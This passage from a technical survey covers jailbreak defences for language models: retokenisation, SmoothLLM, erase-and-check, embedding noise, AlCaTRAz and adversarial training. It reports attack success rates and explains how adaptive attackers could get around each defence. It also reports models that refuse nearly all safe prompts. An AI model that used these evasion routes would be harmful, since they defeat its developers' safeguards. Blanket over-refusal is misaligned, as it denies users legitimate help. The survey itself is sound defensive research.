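Rewording can change a prompt a lot, so Jain and colleagues also tried a milder alteration that keeps every character and changes only how the text divides into tokens. Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merges. BPE-dropout skips each merge with a set probability, called the dropout rate, so the word "studying", normally one token, might become "study" and "ing". At a rate of 0 the tokeniser works as usual, and at 1 it leaves every character separate.

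A dropout rate of 0.4 worked best. It cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. On Falcon-7B, a third open model, the success rate rose from 70% without dropout to 78% with it.

Retokenising also weakened the models' own refusals. With no attack suffix, Vicuna complied with 6% of harmful requests under normal tokenisation and 11% at a dropout rate of 0.4. Guanaco's compliance rose from 31% to 33%. Jain and colleagues read the replies to check that they were coherent. They attribute the rise to refusal training that used normally tokenised text and doesn't fully carry over to broken tokens, and they speculate that fine-tuning with BPE-dropout would repair this. Retokenising lowered AlpacaEval win rates from 54% to 48% for Vicuna and from 53% to 49% for Guanaco. The defence needs no second model, but it makes every prompt longer in tokens.

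For an adaptive test, Jain and colleagues optimised strings of single characters separated by spaces, which dropout cannot break up any further. Against dropout, these strings succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna, compared with 52% for the original suffixes. However, they succeeded only 7% of the time on Vicuna with no defence, so the attack was too weak to test the defence. Jain and colleagues also optimised the strings without dropout, so the search never averaged over random draws.

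### SmoothLLM

To measure how brittle GCG suffixes are, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, randomly changed characters in suffixes that had jailbroken Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Changing 10% of the characters could bring the attack success rate below 1%, depending on the kind of change. The suffixes averaged about 100 characters and spanned 20 tokens, so changing ten characters can alter up to half the tokens.

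SmoothLLM turns this into a defence by running the model several times:

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt and randomly change *q*% of the characters in each. The changes cover the whole prompt, since the defender doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it starts.
2. Generate a reply to every copy.
3. Have a judge label each reply as a jailbreak or not.
4. Take the majority label and return a randomly chosen reply that has it.

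The random change can be an insertion, which adds characters; a swap, which replaces scattered characters with random ones; or a patch, which overwrites one unbroken stretch. A tied vote counts as "not a jailbreak".

Without the defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of AdvBench requests on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama-2. With swaps and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. With only two copies and 10% of characters swapped, success fell to 14% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama-2, because ties go to the defender and the attack therefore has to work on both copies. For their headline comparison, Robey and colleagues tried a range of values for *N* and *q* and reported the best combination, so those figures are somewhat optimistic for a defender who must fix the settings in advance.

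The choice of judge also affected the results. At *q* = 20% with few copies, the measured attack success rate was sometimes higher than at lower values of *q*. The model often replied that the question was a jumble of unrelated words and symbols, and a judge that only looks for refusal phrases counts that reply as a jailbreak.

### What the vote guarantees

*SmoothLLM* includes a formula for the chance that the defence holds. Let α be the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. Each copy gets its own random changes, so the number of copies that resist follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin. The vote holds if the number that resist, *r*, is at least half of *N*:

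$$P(\text{vote resists}) = \sum_{r \,\geq\, N/2} \frac{N!}{r!\,(N-r)!}\;\alpha^{r}(1-\alpha)^{N-r}$$

Suppose the defender takes a majority vote over 11 copies, each of which resists the attack with probability α. If α is 0.7, the majority resists about 92% of the time. If α is 0.4, the majority resists only about 25% of the time, which is worse than a single copy. With 101 copies, the two figures become more than 99.9% and about 2%. Extra copies therefore help the defender only when α is above one half.

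To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is *k*-unstable. This means that the attack fails whenever at least *k* of the suffix's characters have changed, and works whenever fewer have. For swaps, α is then the probability that at least *k* changes hit the suffix. Take a prompt of *m* characters, $m_S$ of them in the suffix, with *M* positions drawn for swapping and an alphabet of *v* characters:

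$$\alpha = \sum_{i=k}^{M} h_i\, b_i, \qquad h_i = \frac{\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}}{\binom{m}{M}}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j=k}^{i} \frac{i!}{j!\,(i-j)!}\; c^{j}(1-c)^{i-j}$$

Here $h_i$ is the probability that exactly *i* of the drawn positions fall in the suffix, and $b_i$ is the probability that at least *k* of those *i* characters really change. Each one changes with probability *c* = 1 − 1/*v*, because a random replacement matches the original character one time in *v*. (The paper prints *M* for $m_S$ in the first binomial coefficient. This looks like a slip, because the probabilities would then not add up to 1.)

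The average Llama-2 attack prompt in their experiments had 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix, and they used an alphabet of 100 characters. Putting these numbers into the formulas gives:

| *k* | Characters swapped | α, one copy resists | Vote of 10 resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 5% | 51% | 66% |
| 8 | 5% | 1% | about 0% |
| 8 | 10% | 79% | 99% |

The guarantee thus falls from near certainty to nothing as *k* rises from 2 to 8. The defender can raise *q* to compensate, but that also damages ordinary prompts.

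The binomial part of this argument is sound, but the weak part is *k*, which is a property of the attacker's suffix rather than the defended model. Robey and colleagues estimated *k* from suffixes that GCG had optimised with no defence present, so the search did not favour strings that still work after characters are changed. An attacker who knows about SmoothLLM can search for a suffix with a high *k*, and the proof sets no upper limit on it.

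The all-or-nothing threshold is also unrealistic. Some characters matter more than others, and in the experiments the success rate fell gradually as *q* rose. A more realistic guarantee would let a damaged suffix work some of the time. Suppose that a suffix with at least *k* changed characters still succeeds with probability ε. Then

$$\alpha \;\geq\; (1-\varepsilon)\,P(\text{at least } k \text{ suffix characters change})$$

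For *k* = 2 and 5% swaps, ε = 0.3 guarantees an α of about 0.7, and ε = 0.6 guarantees only about 0.4. These are the two α values in the 11-copy example, one on each side of the tipping point. The defender can estimate ε for known attacks, but the estimate does not apply to an attack designed to make ε large.

### Attacking through the vote

Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive attack themselves. GCG can't compute gradients through random character changes, so they built a differentiable stand-in that applies the smoothing to tokens, optimised suffixes against it, and tried them on the real defence. With ten copies of the prompt, these suffixes did no better than ones optimised for an undefended model. The journal version of *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2025) still describes the defence as resistant to adaptive GCG.

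The result doesn't establish that SmoothLLM is robust, because suffixes may fail to transfer if the stand-in imitates it poorly. A direct attack may also be possible without a gradient, since Ben-Tov and Sharif found that GCG does about as well without one. An attacker could score each candidate by its average loss over, say, ten randomly altered copies. This would raise the standard search from 256,000 model evaluations to about 2.6 million, or from an hour or two to most of a day. It would be a stronger test than transfer from a stand-in, because the search would optimise over the defence's actual randomness.

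Attackers can also use prompts that were never brittle. PAIR's language model, for example, writes ordinary sentences that survive typos. Robey and colleagues compared defences on the requests from JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark that standardises the requests, the attack prompts and the judge. They ran SmoothLLM with ten copies and *q* = 5%. The averages cover Vicuna, Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

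| Defence | GCG on Vicuna | GCG, average | PAIR on Vicuna | PAIR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 24% | 82% | 53% |
| Delete non-dictionary words | 10% | 4% | 82% | 53% |
| Perplexity filter | 1% | 0.5% | 81% | 36% |
| SmoothLLM | 1% | 0.8% | 47% | 21% |

Against unmodified GCG, a perplexity filter did as well as SmoothLLM without having to generate ten replies to each prompt. Even deleting words that aren't in a dictionary removed most of the attack. SmoothLLM had an advantage against PAIR, more than halving its average success rate, but PAIR still broke Vicuna on nearly half the requests.

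*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) cites outside work in which adaptive attacks on SmoothLLM mostly had success rates above 95%. The footnote citing this work doesn't give the models, requests or search budget, so the figure can't be compared directly with those in the table. But it contradicts the claim that SmoothLLM resists attackers who plan for it.

### What SmoothLLM costs

SmoothLLM generates *N* replies for every prompt. Robey and colleagues argue that this takes little computation compared with the attack, since GCG makes about 256,000 queries to produce a suffix and SmoothLLM makes at most 20 to defend against it. They call this a gap of five to six orders of magnitude, although 256,000 divided by 20 is only 12,800. SmoothLLM took around four seconds per prompt, and GCG took 90 minutes to two hours per suffix. But a suffix may work on many requests once the attacker has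 produced it, while the defence has to run on every prompt from every user.

The defence also makes answers less accurate. Robey and colleagues highlight PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question. With 5% patches and 20 copies, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% on Llama-2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% on Vicuna. Swaps, which protected best against GCG, lowered accuracy further at the same settings, to 64.3% and 66.1%. OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, has four options for each, so guessing scores 25%. Both models scored about 33% without the defence and between 23% and 29% with 5% of characters changed, so they lost much of their advantage over guessing.

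The SmoothLLM paper also describes a variant that sometimes returns the reply to the unaltered prompt. This variant matched the undefended model on an instruction-following benchmark and resisted GCG and PAIR about as well as plain SmoothLLM. But the rule as written returns the unaltered prompt's reply whenever the vote finds no jailbreak, and for a working GCG suffix that reply is the jailbreak. The code behind the results presumably used a different rule.

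A natural way to reduce the damage is to reword the prompt without changing its meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), which Robey and Wong co-wrote, combines Jain and colleagues' rewording with SmoothLLM's vote. According to the paper, character changes give moderate robustness to attacks like PAIR, but the trade-off with ordinary performance is unfavourable. Semantic smoothing needs a second language model to reword the prompts, and that model may need defending too.

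### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, wanted a guarantee that did not depend on how brittle a suffix is. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. To defend against suffixes of up to *d* tokens, it runs the filter on the whole prompt, then deletes up to *d* tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each deletion. If the filter labels any version harmful, the system rejects the prompt. A safe prompt therefore takes *d* + 1 filter calls, or 21 when *d* is 20. A harmful prompt may take fewer, because the procedure stops once the filter labels a version harmful.

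The proof takes only a few lines. Let *P* be a harmful request and *s* a suffix of at most *d* tokens. One of the versions that the procedure checks is *P* + *s* with exactly the suffix deleted, which is *P* itself. If the filter catches *P*, erase-and-check must catch *P* + *s*, whatever tokens the suffix contains. Write *h* for the filter's verdict and *E* for erase-and-check's, with 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. Averaged over a set of harmful requests,

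$$\mathbb{E}\,[E(P+s)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\,[h(P)] \quad \text{for every } s \text{ of at most } d \text{ tokens}$$

The certified detection rate is therefore just the filter's accuracy on clean harmful requests, which can be measured without running an attack. Kumar and colleagues made one filter by instructing Llama 2 to classify text, and it caught 92% of AdvBench's 520 requests. Their other filter, a fine-tuned version of the small, fast language model DistilBERT, caught all 120 requests in the test set. These rates hold against any suffix within the length limit, even if the attacker has every weight and unlimited compute. No other defence described so far has such a guarantee.

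The proof depends on rejecting a prompt if even one of its shortened versions is flagged as harmful. Kumar and colleagues compared this rule with a majority vote over the same versions. A vote can certify suffixes of at most *d*/2 tokens, and often fewer, because a suffix can cause every version that still contains part of it to be misclassified. Kumar and colleagues could drop the vote because attackers have a reason to make harmful prompts look safe but little reason to make safe prompts look harmful.

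The drawback is that false alarms accumulate. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of texts, independently each time, 21 checks would flag about 19% of safe prompts. Erase-and-check did much better in tests, correctly passing at least 97% of safe prompts with the Llama 2 filter and 98% with DistilBERT, for limits up to 30 tokens. Kumar and colleagues had trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts and told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request was incomplete. However, the safe prompts were easy cases. They were written by ChatGPT, averaged about 14 tokens, and asked for things like an explanation of supply and demand. Real traffic would be a harder test because it includes longer prompts and innocent questions about dangerous subjects.

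The guarantee leaves several attacks uncovered:

- A suffix longer than *d* tokens has no certificate. Raising *d* takes more filter calls and creates more chances of a false alarm.
- An attacker who rewords the harmful request itself, as PAIR does, is outside the threat model, which allows only additions.
- The 92% is an average over a fixed list of requests. An attacker is free to look for wordings among the 8% that the filter misses, and needs no suffix to get those past it.

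Kumar and colleagues extended the method to additions elsewhere in the prompt, but the number of checks rises quickly. If the adversarial block can be anywhere, the procedure has to check the prompt with each possible block of up to *d* tokens deleted, which makes about 600 versions of a 40-token prompt when *d* is 20. If the adversarial tokens can be scattered, it has to do the same for every possible subset of tokens. With the fast DistilBERT filter and short test prompts, this took 28 seconds per prompt for six scattered tokens.

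Three variants of the method need less computation but give no certificate. RandEC checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and detected more than 90% of adversarial prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens. Another variant repeatedly deletes the token whose removal makes the rest look most harmful. It detected 94% of adversarial prompts after nine deletions, while flagging fewer than 4% of safe prompts. A third uses the filter's gradients to choose which tokens to delete, and detected 76%.

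For these tests, Kumar and colleagues ran GCG against the DistilBERT filter, and 20-token suffixes fooled the bare filter every time. The search targeted the filter but didn't account for the deletions. RandEC checks the version with exactly the suffix removed only 30% of the time, so most of its success must have come from versions with too much or too little deleted. An attacker could optimise the suffix to keep fooling the filter when part of it is missing, so that some of these inexact deletions would no longer expose the prompt. This wouldn't work against the full procedure, which always checks the version with exactly the suffix removed.

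### Adding noise to embeddings

Changing characters is a crude way to disturb a prompt, because one wrong letter can split a familiar word into several meaningless tokens. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024) instead add random noise to the token embeddings. Their defence, RESTA, makes ten noisy versions of the user's part of the prompt and leaves the system prompt unchanged. The model predicts the next token for each version, and the most common prediction is added to the reply. All ten versions then continue from that token. Unlike SmoothLLM, RESTA doesn't need a judge to label whole replies.

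The vote covers only the first 20 tokens of the reply because Hase and colleagues, like the designers of GCG, reason that the opening determines the rest. The model then generates the remaining tokens from the original prompt without noise, so the extra computation is limited to the start of each reply.

Hase and colleagues compared four kinds of noise. The simplest moves an embedding in a random direction. Another changes only the vector's length, in the hope that its direction carries the meaning. They tested Vicuna-13B on JailbreakBench's 100 GCG prompts, 82 PAIR prompts and 100 prompts from a gradient-free random search, and Llama-2-7B on only the random-search prompts. They report a better balance of robustness and answer quality than SmoothLLM's. When they kept the token-by-token vote but changed characters instead of embeddings, the balance was generally poor, which suggests that the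 embedding noise itself mattered.

The evaluation was static, since all the prompts came from earlier attacks on undefended models. An adaptive attack may be easier to build here than against SmoothLLM, because adding noise to a vector doesn't block the gradient, and an attacker could average the gradient over several noisy copies in the usual way. The switch-off after 20 tokens may be another weakness, since a suffix that produced a harmless opening and turned the reply towards compliance later would face no defence.

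### A learned alteration from 2026

By 2026, this line of work had extended from random alterations to learned ones. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš and colleagues use genetic programming, which breeds and mutates candidate rules over many generations, to learn which punctuation marks to insert and where. The resulting fixed rule rewrites every prompt once. The model then generates a single reply, so the defence avoids SmoothLLM's repeated queries. Most of the computation goes into learning the rule, since testing 50 rules on 230 prompts in each of 105 generations takes about 1.2 million model calls.

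They tested the rule on 33 open models with 22 kinds of attack. A judge model scored each reply from 0, for no help at all, to 10, for full compliance. For ordinary questions, a high score means a useful answer:

| Defence | Mean score on attacks | Attack replies scoring 8 to 10 | Mean score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 8.62 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 6.0% | 1.10 |
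| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 52.7% | 8.28 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 8.35 |

RA-LLM is an earlier defence that randomly drops tokens. In this set-up, Llama Guard blocked nearly everything, including harmless questions, though Reš and colleagues caution that this may reflect their settings for it. AlcaTRAz roughly halved the share of seriously harmful replies and hardly affected ordinary questions, although those were all short, single questions from Quora. The same judge model guided the search for the rule and scored the final test, so the rule may partly be fitted to that judge. Reš and colleagues also didn't compare the rule with inserting the same amount of punctuation at random, so it isn't clear that the learning helped.

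Reš and colleagues did not test AlcaTRAz against an adaptive attacker, and they claim no robustness to one. Their results suggest it may be vulnerable. Random search, which optimises a suffix without gradients, held up best among the attacks they tried. Its median score was 10 without the defence and 8 with it, even though the attack prompts were fixed in advance. AlcaTRAz's fixed rule is also easier to plan around than a random one, because an attacker who knows it can apply it to every candidate during the search without averaging over random draws.

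## Adversarial training, from text attacks to embedding attacks, 2023 to 2026

Adversarial training changes the model's weights, unlike filters and altered prompts. The developer attacks the model during training, teaches it to refuse under attack, then repeats the process on the updated model. This had been the most effective way to make image classifiers resist small changes to the input. It took longer to reach language models because each text attack takes so much computation.

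### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training nests one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *x* is an input with correct label *y*, δ is a change to the input from an allowed set $\mathcal{B}$, and ℓ is the loss. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the δ that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer problem by adjusting the weights to lower the loss on that worst case. Each update to the weights can make a different δ the worst one, so the trainer has to solve the inner problem repeatedly.

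For images, the usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random change, takes a step that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the allowed set if it has left it, and repeats. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* that this makes training take about ten times as much computation as usual. They say practical systems rarely use adversarial training because of this extra computation and a frequent loss of accuracy on normal inputs.

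Adversarial training takes far more compute for text. GCG uses 256,000 evaluations per suffix, so generating new attacks on 4,000 training prompts would take about a billion evaluations, not counting the training itself.

In 2023, Jain and colleagues trained a model on human-written attacks instead of searching for new ones. Because the attack prompts were fixed before training began, the procedure had an outer problem, training the model to refuse those prompts, but no inner one, finding new prompts that would work on the updated weights. GCG still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time after this training.

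### R2D2 and its pool of suffixes

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which runs a GCG search inside the training loop. A single GCG attack on a 7B model took 20 minutes on one A100 GPU, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them a little at a time.

1. Draw eight prompts at random from the pool.
2. Run five GCG steps on each, against the model as it now stands.
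3. Compute the losses on the improved prompts and on ordinary conversations, and update the weights.

After every 50 updates, R2D2 resets 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

Two of the losses use the attack prompts. With *t* as the compliant opening that GCG is trying to force, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x)$$

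The away loss directly opposes the attacker by penalising the model for assigning probability to the target. The loss is 2.3 when that probability is 90% and only about 0.1 when it is 10%, so it matters less once the target has become unlikely. The toward loss continues to train the model to produce a fixed refusal. A third loss, on ordinary conversations from UltraChat, is meant to keep the model useful.

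The full run of 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. It drew from the pool 4,000 times, and a new 20-minute search each time would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours. But the attacks were weaker than usual, because each place in the pool received about 110 GCG steps in total, some of them before a reset, compared with 500 in a standard search.

Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way and then attacked it with GCG, which succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The trained model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, below the 6.5 scored by Mistral's own instruction-tuned version.

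However, R2D2 trains models against GCG itself. It helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and the related TAP, in which another language model writes the prompts. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that training might need to include several different attacks.

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko and colleagues exploited this weakness. Their standard prompt template did not work well on R2D2, even with a random search for a suffix. They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one structure, a request followed by an adversarial suffix, so they switched to an in-context learning prompt, which gives the model an example to follow. This succeeded on 90% of requests without any search. Adding a random search, with a target word suited to the new prompt, raised the success rate to 100%.

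The attack did not need gradients, so it could work on R2D2 even though GCG had difficulty lowering its loss on that model. The same in-context prompt was less effective on other models, including Llama-2-Chat. Andriushchenko and colleagues had looked for what R2D2 in particular was sensitive to.

### Robust because it refuses everything

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, reran R2D2 on Mistral-7B and tested the model at several points during training. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. One test replayed a fixed set of GCG prompts at every point. Another used 400 HarmBench requests to generate new attacks against the current version of the model. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and had three annotators rate the model's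 answers to 60 harmless prompts.

| | Update 50 | Update 250 | Update 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of replayed GCG prompts | 0% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| Success of new GCG prompts | 0% | 41.5% | 61.3% |
| Success of new prompts from the genetic AutoDAN | 0% | 15.8% | 27.0% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 100% | 66.4% | 22.8% |
| Harmless prompts with a clearly helpful answer | 0% | 15% | 25% |

At update 50 no attack worked, but the model also refused every safe prompt. The model became easier to attack as it became more useful. Testing with replayed prompts missed most of this vulnerability. At update 250 the model looked almost secure against them, but a new search succeeded about twelve times as often.

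Lan and colleagues' final 61.3% is about ten times the 5.9% that Mazeika and colleagues reported after the same number of updates. Both ran GCG afresh, so replayed prompts can't explain the difference. LoRA may explain some of it, and Lan and colleagues trained only once, with one random seed. R2D2's results evidently depend a lot on how the training is done.

Their measurements also suggest that robustness and usefulness were hard to separate because the directions in the model's internal activations that could restore robustness also controlled over-refusal. At update 500, they removed three directions that control refusal from one layer. This cut the success of the replayed prompts from 25% to zero, but raised refusals of safe prompts from 22.8% to 96.8%.

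### Forbidding a single word

These failures may occur because harm is hard to define and refusal training therefore leaves gaps at the edges of the definition. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) tested a case without this ambiguity, in which an output was unsafe if and only if it contained the word "purple".

ChatGPT wrote 3,552 questions that might call for the word "purple", such as what colour red and blue make. Three 7B models were then fine-tuned on pairs of answers, one with the word and one without, to prefer the answer without it. All three avoided "purple" on every ordinary test question. But a GCG suffix, optimised on ten questions to make replies start with "Purple", overcame this training almost every time.

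Kim and colleagues next collected ten such suffixes, added them at random to half of the training prompts, and trained the models further. They tested the result on ten new suffixes, which they had optimised against the models from before this extra training. Finally, they optimised suffixes against the new models. The table gives the share of test questions on which each model avoided the word:

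| Model | Fine-tuned only, with GCG suffixes | After adversarial training, new suffixes for the old model | After adversarial training, re-optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 1.1% | 100% | 8.7% |
| Vicuna | 3.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0% | 100% | 7.7% |

The defence failed once the search ran on the models' current weights. It appeared to succeed in the middle column, where the suffixes were new to the models but came from searches on the old weights.

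Adversarial training made attacks harder to find. On Llama-IT, GCG needed a 20-token suffix and 100 steps to break the original model. It needed 100 tokens and 500 steps after fine-tuning, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after adversarial training. Llama-2-Chat resisted until Kim and colleagues left the chat template out of the search.

The experiment shows that a perfect definition doesn't make refusal robust. It is weaker evidence about R2D2, because Kim and colleagues trained on ten suffixes chosen in advance and didn't search for new ones as the weights changed. They also point out that checking the output for the forbidden word would easily solve this problem. A company that runs the model on its own servers can do this, but one that has released the weights can't.

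### Attacking the embeddings during training

R2D2 made the inner problem cheaper by reusing old suffixes. A different approach, which appeared in 2024, is to give up on text during training and attack the embedding vectors. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, set out the objective of the best-known version, continuous adversarial training (CAT). Its inner problem is

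$$\delta^{*} = \underset{\|\delta_i\|_2\,\leq\,\epsilon\ \text{for every } i}{\arg\max}\;\log p_\theta\big(y \mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

Here *x* is a harmful request, *E*(*x*) is its sequence of embedding vectors, and *y* is a harmful answer. The attacker may move each vector by a distance of at most ε, in any direction. With *r* as a safe reply, *u* as an ordinary instruction and *b* as its answer, the outer problem is

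$$\min_\theta\;\left\{-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(r\mid E(x)+\delta^{*})}{p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^{*})}\right]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(b\mid u)\big]\right\}$$

The first term trains the model to make the safe reply more likely than the harmful one, even under attack, and α sets the weight of this term. The second term trains the model to keep answering ordinary instructions.

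Embedding attacks take less compute because they need no trial swaps. The attacker can move every vector at once, in steps small enough for the gradient to be accurate. A handful of PGD steps is enough. Fu and Wang ran CAT on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 13 to 16 minutes, though they trained only LoRA matrices in some of the layers.

CAT's training would not obviously help against text attacks. It slightly changes the vectors of the existing request, while a GCG suffix adds 20 new ones. Suffix attacks are therefore outside the set CAT trains on, and even if CAT always found the worst perturbation in that set, the model would not be guaranteed to resist them.

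A companion method, Continuous Adversarial Preference Optimization (CAPO), doesn't need the ordinary instructions. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, write its loss in terms of how far the attacked model has moved from the original model, $\theta_0$:

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(r\mid E(x)+\delta^{*})}{p_{\theta_0}(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^{*})}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

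(The paper puts a minus sign in front of the square, apparently by mistake, since training would then push *h* away from its target.) If β is 0.25, the target for *h* is 2, so the odds of the safe reply over the harmful one should be about 7.4 times as high under attack as in the original model without an attack. The loss doesn't reward going beyond that, which limits how far the model drifts towards refusing everything.

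### Attacking the layers inside

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack deeper into the network. It leaves the embeddings alone and perturbs the hidden states, the vectors that one layer passes to the next. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, give the objective for a classifier:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\tilde{H}\in\mathcal{B}(H_l(x),\,\epsilon)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x;\tilde{H}),y\big)\Big]$$

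$H_l(x)$ holds the hidden states at layer *l*, and the attacker may replace them with any nearby $\tilde{H}$. The first term keeps the classifier accurate on normal inputs.

LAT still requires a lot of computation. He and colleagues estimate that the attack accounts for about two-thirds of it when each update uses eight attack steps. They used a pruned copy of the model to search for attacks and restricted the defence to small corrections of the hidden states. Together, these changes cut computation per update by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. The corrections also had to cover a window of tokens at the end of the prompt. When they covered only the last token, the attack reached that token through the unprotected ones before it.

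Researchers disagree about which layer to attack. Altinisik and colleagues argue for the layer whose data vary in the fewest directions relative to its size, because perturbations there are most likely to produce inputs unlike any real data. In encoder models such as BERT, which are mostly used as classifiers, this was the last layer, and attacking it cut training time to between a quarter and a third of the usual. In models that generate text, including Llama-2, Vicuna and Mistral, it was always the first layer, so by their criterion a chat model gains nothing from attacks on deeper layers.

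Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) builds on earlier work that found that removing one direction from a model's activations can stop it from refusing. According to Lan and colleagues, ReFAT removes such a direction during training to simulate an attack, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. This avoids an inner search for attacks, but the training covers only attacks that work in roughly the same way.

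### What the embedding methods achieved

Fu and Wang tested CAT and their own variant, ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the embedding matrix. They used 100 harmful requests and six existing attacks, and sent each attack prompt to the model five times. To measure usefulness they compared answers to AlpacaEval's everyday instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, using Llama-3-70B as judge. These are the success rates for GCG and the win rates in that comparison:

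| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | Win rate, no defence | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
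| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT made GCG much less effective on every model, although its training included no text attacks. It also worked against attacks that write ordinary sentences, such as PAIR, whose success rate fell from 64.4% to 7.8% on Vicuna and from 56.0% to 12.2% on Mistral. But CAT could also severely reduce a model's usefulness. Mistral lost most of its ability to answer everyday questions, with its win rate falling from 91% to 16%.

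Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness. The results for Vicuna and Mistral support this, but on Llama-3.1 the win rate fell by another 16 points with little extra protection. Fu and Wang also set the weight α on the adversarial loss to 0.5 for CAT and 0.1 for ER-CAT, and the lower weight could by itself explain why Vicuna and Mistral stayed more useful. Varying the strength of the new penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 changed the results little and in no clear pattern. They attribute this to the optimiser, but how much the penalty contributes remains unclear.

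MixAT (2025), by Dékány and colleagues, trains on text attacks and embedding attacks together. It adds paraphrases of the harmful requests to the training data and perturbs embeddings as CAT does, with a running time similar to CAT's. Zhang and colleagues tested MixAT's released models and introduced WARDEN, which changes how CAT, CAPO or MixAT combines the losses from its training examples.

Most training averages the losses in a batch, so a rare attack that still works can disappear among many that no longer do. WARDEN replaces the average with

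$$\tau\,\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\,\mathcal{L}_i/\tau}\right)$$

plus a term that doesn't depend on the examples. Suppose a batch of four attacks has losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Their average is 2, and each attack has a quarter of the influence on the update. With τ = 10 the formula gives 2.2, and the hardest attack has a third of the influence. With τ = 1 it gives 3.7, and the hardest attack has 95%. WARDEN adjusts τ during training, either by learning it along with the weights or by solving for the best value at each update.

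Zhang and colleagues evaluated the methods on 40 HarmBench requests. These are the success rates for GCG. The WARDEN rows use the version that solves for τ, except for MixAT, where they tested only the learned version:

| Training | Zephyr-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 87.5% | 32.5% | 10% |
| CAT, retrained | 22.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 22.5% |
| CAT with WARDEN | 20% | 17.5% | 20% | 17.5% |
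| CAPO, retrained | 22.5% | 55% | 0% | not tested |
| CAPO with WARDEN | 5% | 27.5% | 0% | not tested |
| MixAT, released model | 0% | not tested | not tested | 12.5% |
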